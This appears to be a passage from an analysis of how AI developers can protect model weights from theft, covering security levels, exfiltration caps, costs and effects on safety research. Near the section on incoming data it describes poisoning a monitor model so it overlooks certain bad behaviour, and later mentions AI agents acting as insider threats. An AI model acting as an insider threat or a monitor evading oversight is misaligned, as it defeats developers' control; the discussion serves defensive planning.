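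In its 2025 framework, OpenAI set out a "High" security standard without saying which attackers it should stop, and left a stricter "Critical" standard for later. Google DeepMind recommended roughly SL4 for models that could do AI research with essentially no human involvement, and roughly SL3 for slightly less capable models, but stressed that these were only recommendations. All three companies reserved the option to weaken their safeguards if a competitor went ahead without comparable ones. None claimed in its policy that it could already stop a state's top-priority operation.

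### Whether anyone can protect a file in use

Ladish called the problem quite solvable, but in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* he said the necessary research might take as long as five years and guessed that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget.

He didn't expect companies to pay that much voluntarily, since those that did would fall behind those that didn't. He therefore wanted the government involved. The government also employs the best attackers, who could test whether a company's defences work against a state. But he worried about giving a government exclusive control of very powerful AI.

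Brundage thinks weights are easier to protect than a company's other secrets, because they are huge and almost nobody, including most of the developer's own researchers, needs to read them directly. He would keep them in a heavily secured system. Software and hardware at both ends of each cable connected to it would let through only certain kinds of questions and answers, up to a daily limit, and anything unusual would trigger a careful review.

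Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic, which reached internal messages but reportedly not the weights, fits his distinction. It is weak evidence about attacks by states, which can spend far more time and money.

The cap on outgoing data can slow the theft of weights, but it also limits how much the model can be used. Suppose a developer wants to keep two terabytes of weights from leaving a data centre within two years. Two years is about 63 million seconds, so the developer must limit outgoing data to about 32 kilobytes a second. At four bytes per token, that allows about 8,000 tokens a second, or 160 AI agents producing 50 tokens a second each. This would be enough for a small research team but not for a company with millions of customers.

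A thief might also settle for a compressed copy. If a trillion-parameter model stored at half a byte per parameter were good enough, the thief could get it out in six months, but only by using the entire connection the whole time without anyone noticing.

A tight cap is less of a burden if the developer mostly uses the model itself. Thiergart and colleagues expect this to happen as labs automate their research and get less of a model's value from selling access to it. The models most worth stealing may therefore be somewhat easier to isolate than today's commercial chatbots.

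One proposed standard for good security was that a top-priority Chinese operation to steal the weights should have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing over two years. A commenter who used to work in formal security didn't think anyone could reasonably expect to protect a file in use that well, and saw no solution except not to create the model.

The commenter also thought no company would accept the isolation and supply rules that RAND describes. In the commenter's experience, clients who asked for very strong security refused to do what it required, then usually adopted an inadequate substitute and claimed it was just as good.

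The doubt about whether companies are willing to adopt strong security has more support than the doubt about whether it is technically feasible. A hardware limit on outgoing data would slow even an attacker who had taken over all the software inside, though it wouldn't stop an employee from walking out with a drive. But the companies' policies suggest that they won't pay for SL5 alone. This may also be why the commenter who answered Braun considered security less tractable than technical safety work. A few researchers can develop a safety technique on their own, whereas strong security changes how everyone in a company works.

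### Slower research

Brundage points out that a company can't accept a security measure that halves the speed of its research or drives its researchers to a competitor. Some government methods may not be possible. Frontier American labs depend on many foreign citizens, so they can't require everyone to have a security clearance.

One safety researcher argued in 2025 that strict security might hurt safety research more than research on making models more capable, but still urged companies to adopt it anyway. Nobody has a good general theory of how to align AI, so safety researchers learn mostly by experimenting on the most capable model available. They try a training method and see how the model responds, or look for ways around their own monitoring. Strict security would let fewer people run these experiments, rule out some of them, and delay others until they were approved.

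Interpretability researchers might be among the worst affected. They often need to export large amounts of data, which could reveal too much about the weights. Safety teams would also hear less about each other's results and might not be allowed to use the newest models as assistants.

Capabilities research would face many of the same obstacles, and nobody seems to have measured whether it or safety research would slow down more. Good tools could reduce the slowdown for both. The SL5 draft allows interpretability work inside the weight enclaves, and RAND expects secure interfaces to ease much of the conflict between security and productivity. But if only a few people can use those interfaces, a company might give most of the access to the teams building its next product.

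In the formula, slower safety research lowers *m*, the share of harm that other measures would prevent if the weights were secure. Suppose *m* is 0.4, the chance of theft is 50 per cent and none of the other measures survives a theft. Those measures then prevent 20 per cent of the harm. If strict security cuts the chance of theft to 20 per cent but slower research reduces *m* to 0.3, they prevent 24 per cent. If *m* falls to 0.25, they prevent 20 per cent again, so the only benefit of strict security is preventing any harm that theft does directly.

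Strong security would also make outside evaluators' work harder. In the SL5 draft, only people with the developer's highest clearance may enter protected areas without an escort. Testers from a group such as METR would probably have to pass the developer's vetting or work under supervision, and use the developer's tools for their experiments. They might also need permission to take their results off-site. Anthropic plans to give some outside reviewers nearly complete versions of its risk reports. This is easier to arrange than letting them test the model, but a reviewer who only reads a report has to rely on the developer's experiments.

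A developer could let outside testers use its newest model in a secure room. Shutting them out might reduce the risk of theft, but the developer might then miss a danger unrelated to theft.

### Data coming in

Even a network that lets almost no data out may have to take in huge amounts for training. Someone who can't steal a model could try to sabotage it by planting harmful examples in that data. They might target a smaller model that the developer uses as a monitor, so that it learns to overlook certain kinds of bad behaviour. The developer's safeguards would then fail even though nobody had copied the weights.

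Thiergart and colleagues want developers to hold all outside data in a separate area until software and people have checked it. They acknowledge that no current method reliably catches data planted by a sophisticated attacker, so the checks would delay research and could still miss such data.

Outside software carries a similar risk. A lab uses many packages that small groups of volunteers maintain, and a spy could slip malicious code into one of them. The lab could write its own replacements, but far fewer people would use them, so bugs might go unnoticed for longer. If it hired many new engineers to write them, it would also have more insiders to worry about.

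### AI help with defence

AI may make some of this work cheaper. Newcomer's *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* interviewed founders in September 2026 who were already using frontier models to find flaws in their own systems. Erik Bernhardsson of Modal, an AI infrastructure company, said his company used the models to replace some of the work of expensive consultants. Jean-Denis Greze of the start-up Town said continuous security monitoring used to cost too much to be worthwhile, but no longer does.

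Attackers can use the same models, and Bernhardsson said that someone can now exploit a flaw within hours. But defenders can search their own code before anyone else sees it, which gives them an advantage. Another founder said that many of the flaws AI had found were in older systems. If so, a single clean-up could help defenders a lot, and new flaws might then become rarer.

A developer with the best model could use it to rewrite insecure software or watch for suspicious behaviour by staff. Anthropic wants to use AI to search its records for signs of human or AI insider threats. But the model doing this work needs wide access to the company's systems, which makes it a possible insider threat itself, as OpenAI's agents were in July.

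AI also can't do much to speed up the slowest parts of SL5. It may help design a secure chip or building, but manufacturers and builders still need time to produce them. If AI will soon make software security cheap, a developer might do best to spend now on facilities and hardware and leave some of the software work until later.

### When only the strongest states can get in

A developer that reaches SL4 but not SL5 might still lose its weights to a state that gives the theft top priority. But even the most capable states run only a handful of such operations, whereas RAND says the leading agencies can each carry out more than 100 ordinary ones a year. A state would have to choose the model over other important targets, and it couldn't count on stealing every new version. Ladish adds that each attack using a software flaw unknown to defenders may expose it, and finding another can cost millions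 of dollars.

Partial security also changes who the thieves are. A government that steals a model usually has reasons to keep it from terrorists and rival governments, so few others may get it for some time. The government would probably also try to keep the model dependable, so the survival share could be higher than after a theft by a criminal group. These advantages last only while the government guards its copy, because anyone who steals that copy avoids the developer's defences.

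Partial security protects much less against the scenario Aschenbrenner fears most, in which China steals a model that can automate AI research. China is one of the few attackers that SL4 might not stop, and it would have strong reasons to prioritize such a theft.

A developer also has to strengthen all its defences together. RAND warns that spending more on software security doesn't make up for weak protection against bribery or break-ins. If a researcher leaves a second copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server, even a weak attacker may be able to steal it.

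### Choosing the next step

The table lists invented costs for four projects, including the value of delayed research. A point of risk is a reduction of one percentage point in the chance of a catastrophe.

| Next step | Risk removed | Cost | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| From SL2 to SL3 | 2 points | $100 million | $50 million |
| Better safeguards | 1 point | $200 million | $200 million |
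| From SL3 to SL4 | 1.5 points | $600 million | $400 million |
| From SL4 to SL5 | 2 points | $4 billion | $2 billion |

A developer at SL2 should improve its security first. Once it reaches SL3, it should improve its safeguards next, even though moving to SL4 would remove more risk in total. SL4 would cost the developer less if others helped pay for it. Brundage wants governments and philanthropists to help fund confidential computing and free software that lets staff use a model without being able to copy it. If that cut the developer's bill for SL4 to $225 million, each point of risk removed would cost $150 million, and the developer should move to SL4 before improving its safeguards.

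The developer would have to recalculate after each step, because safeguards become more valuable as theft becomes less likely. It would also have to guess most of the figures. RAND's experts couldn't agree on whether SL5 would stop a determined state, so the two points in the last row could easily be zero.
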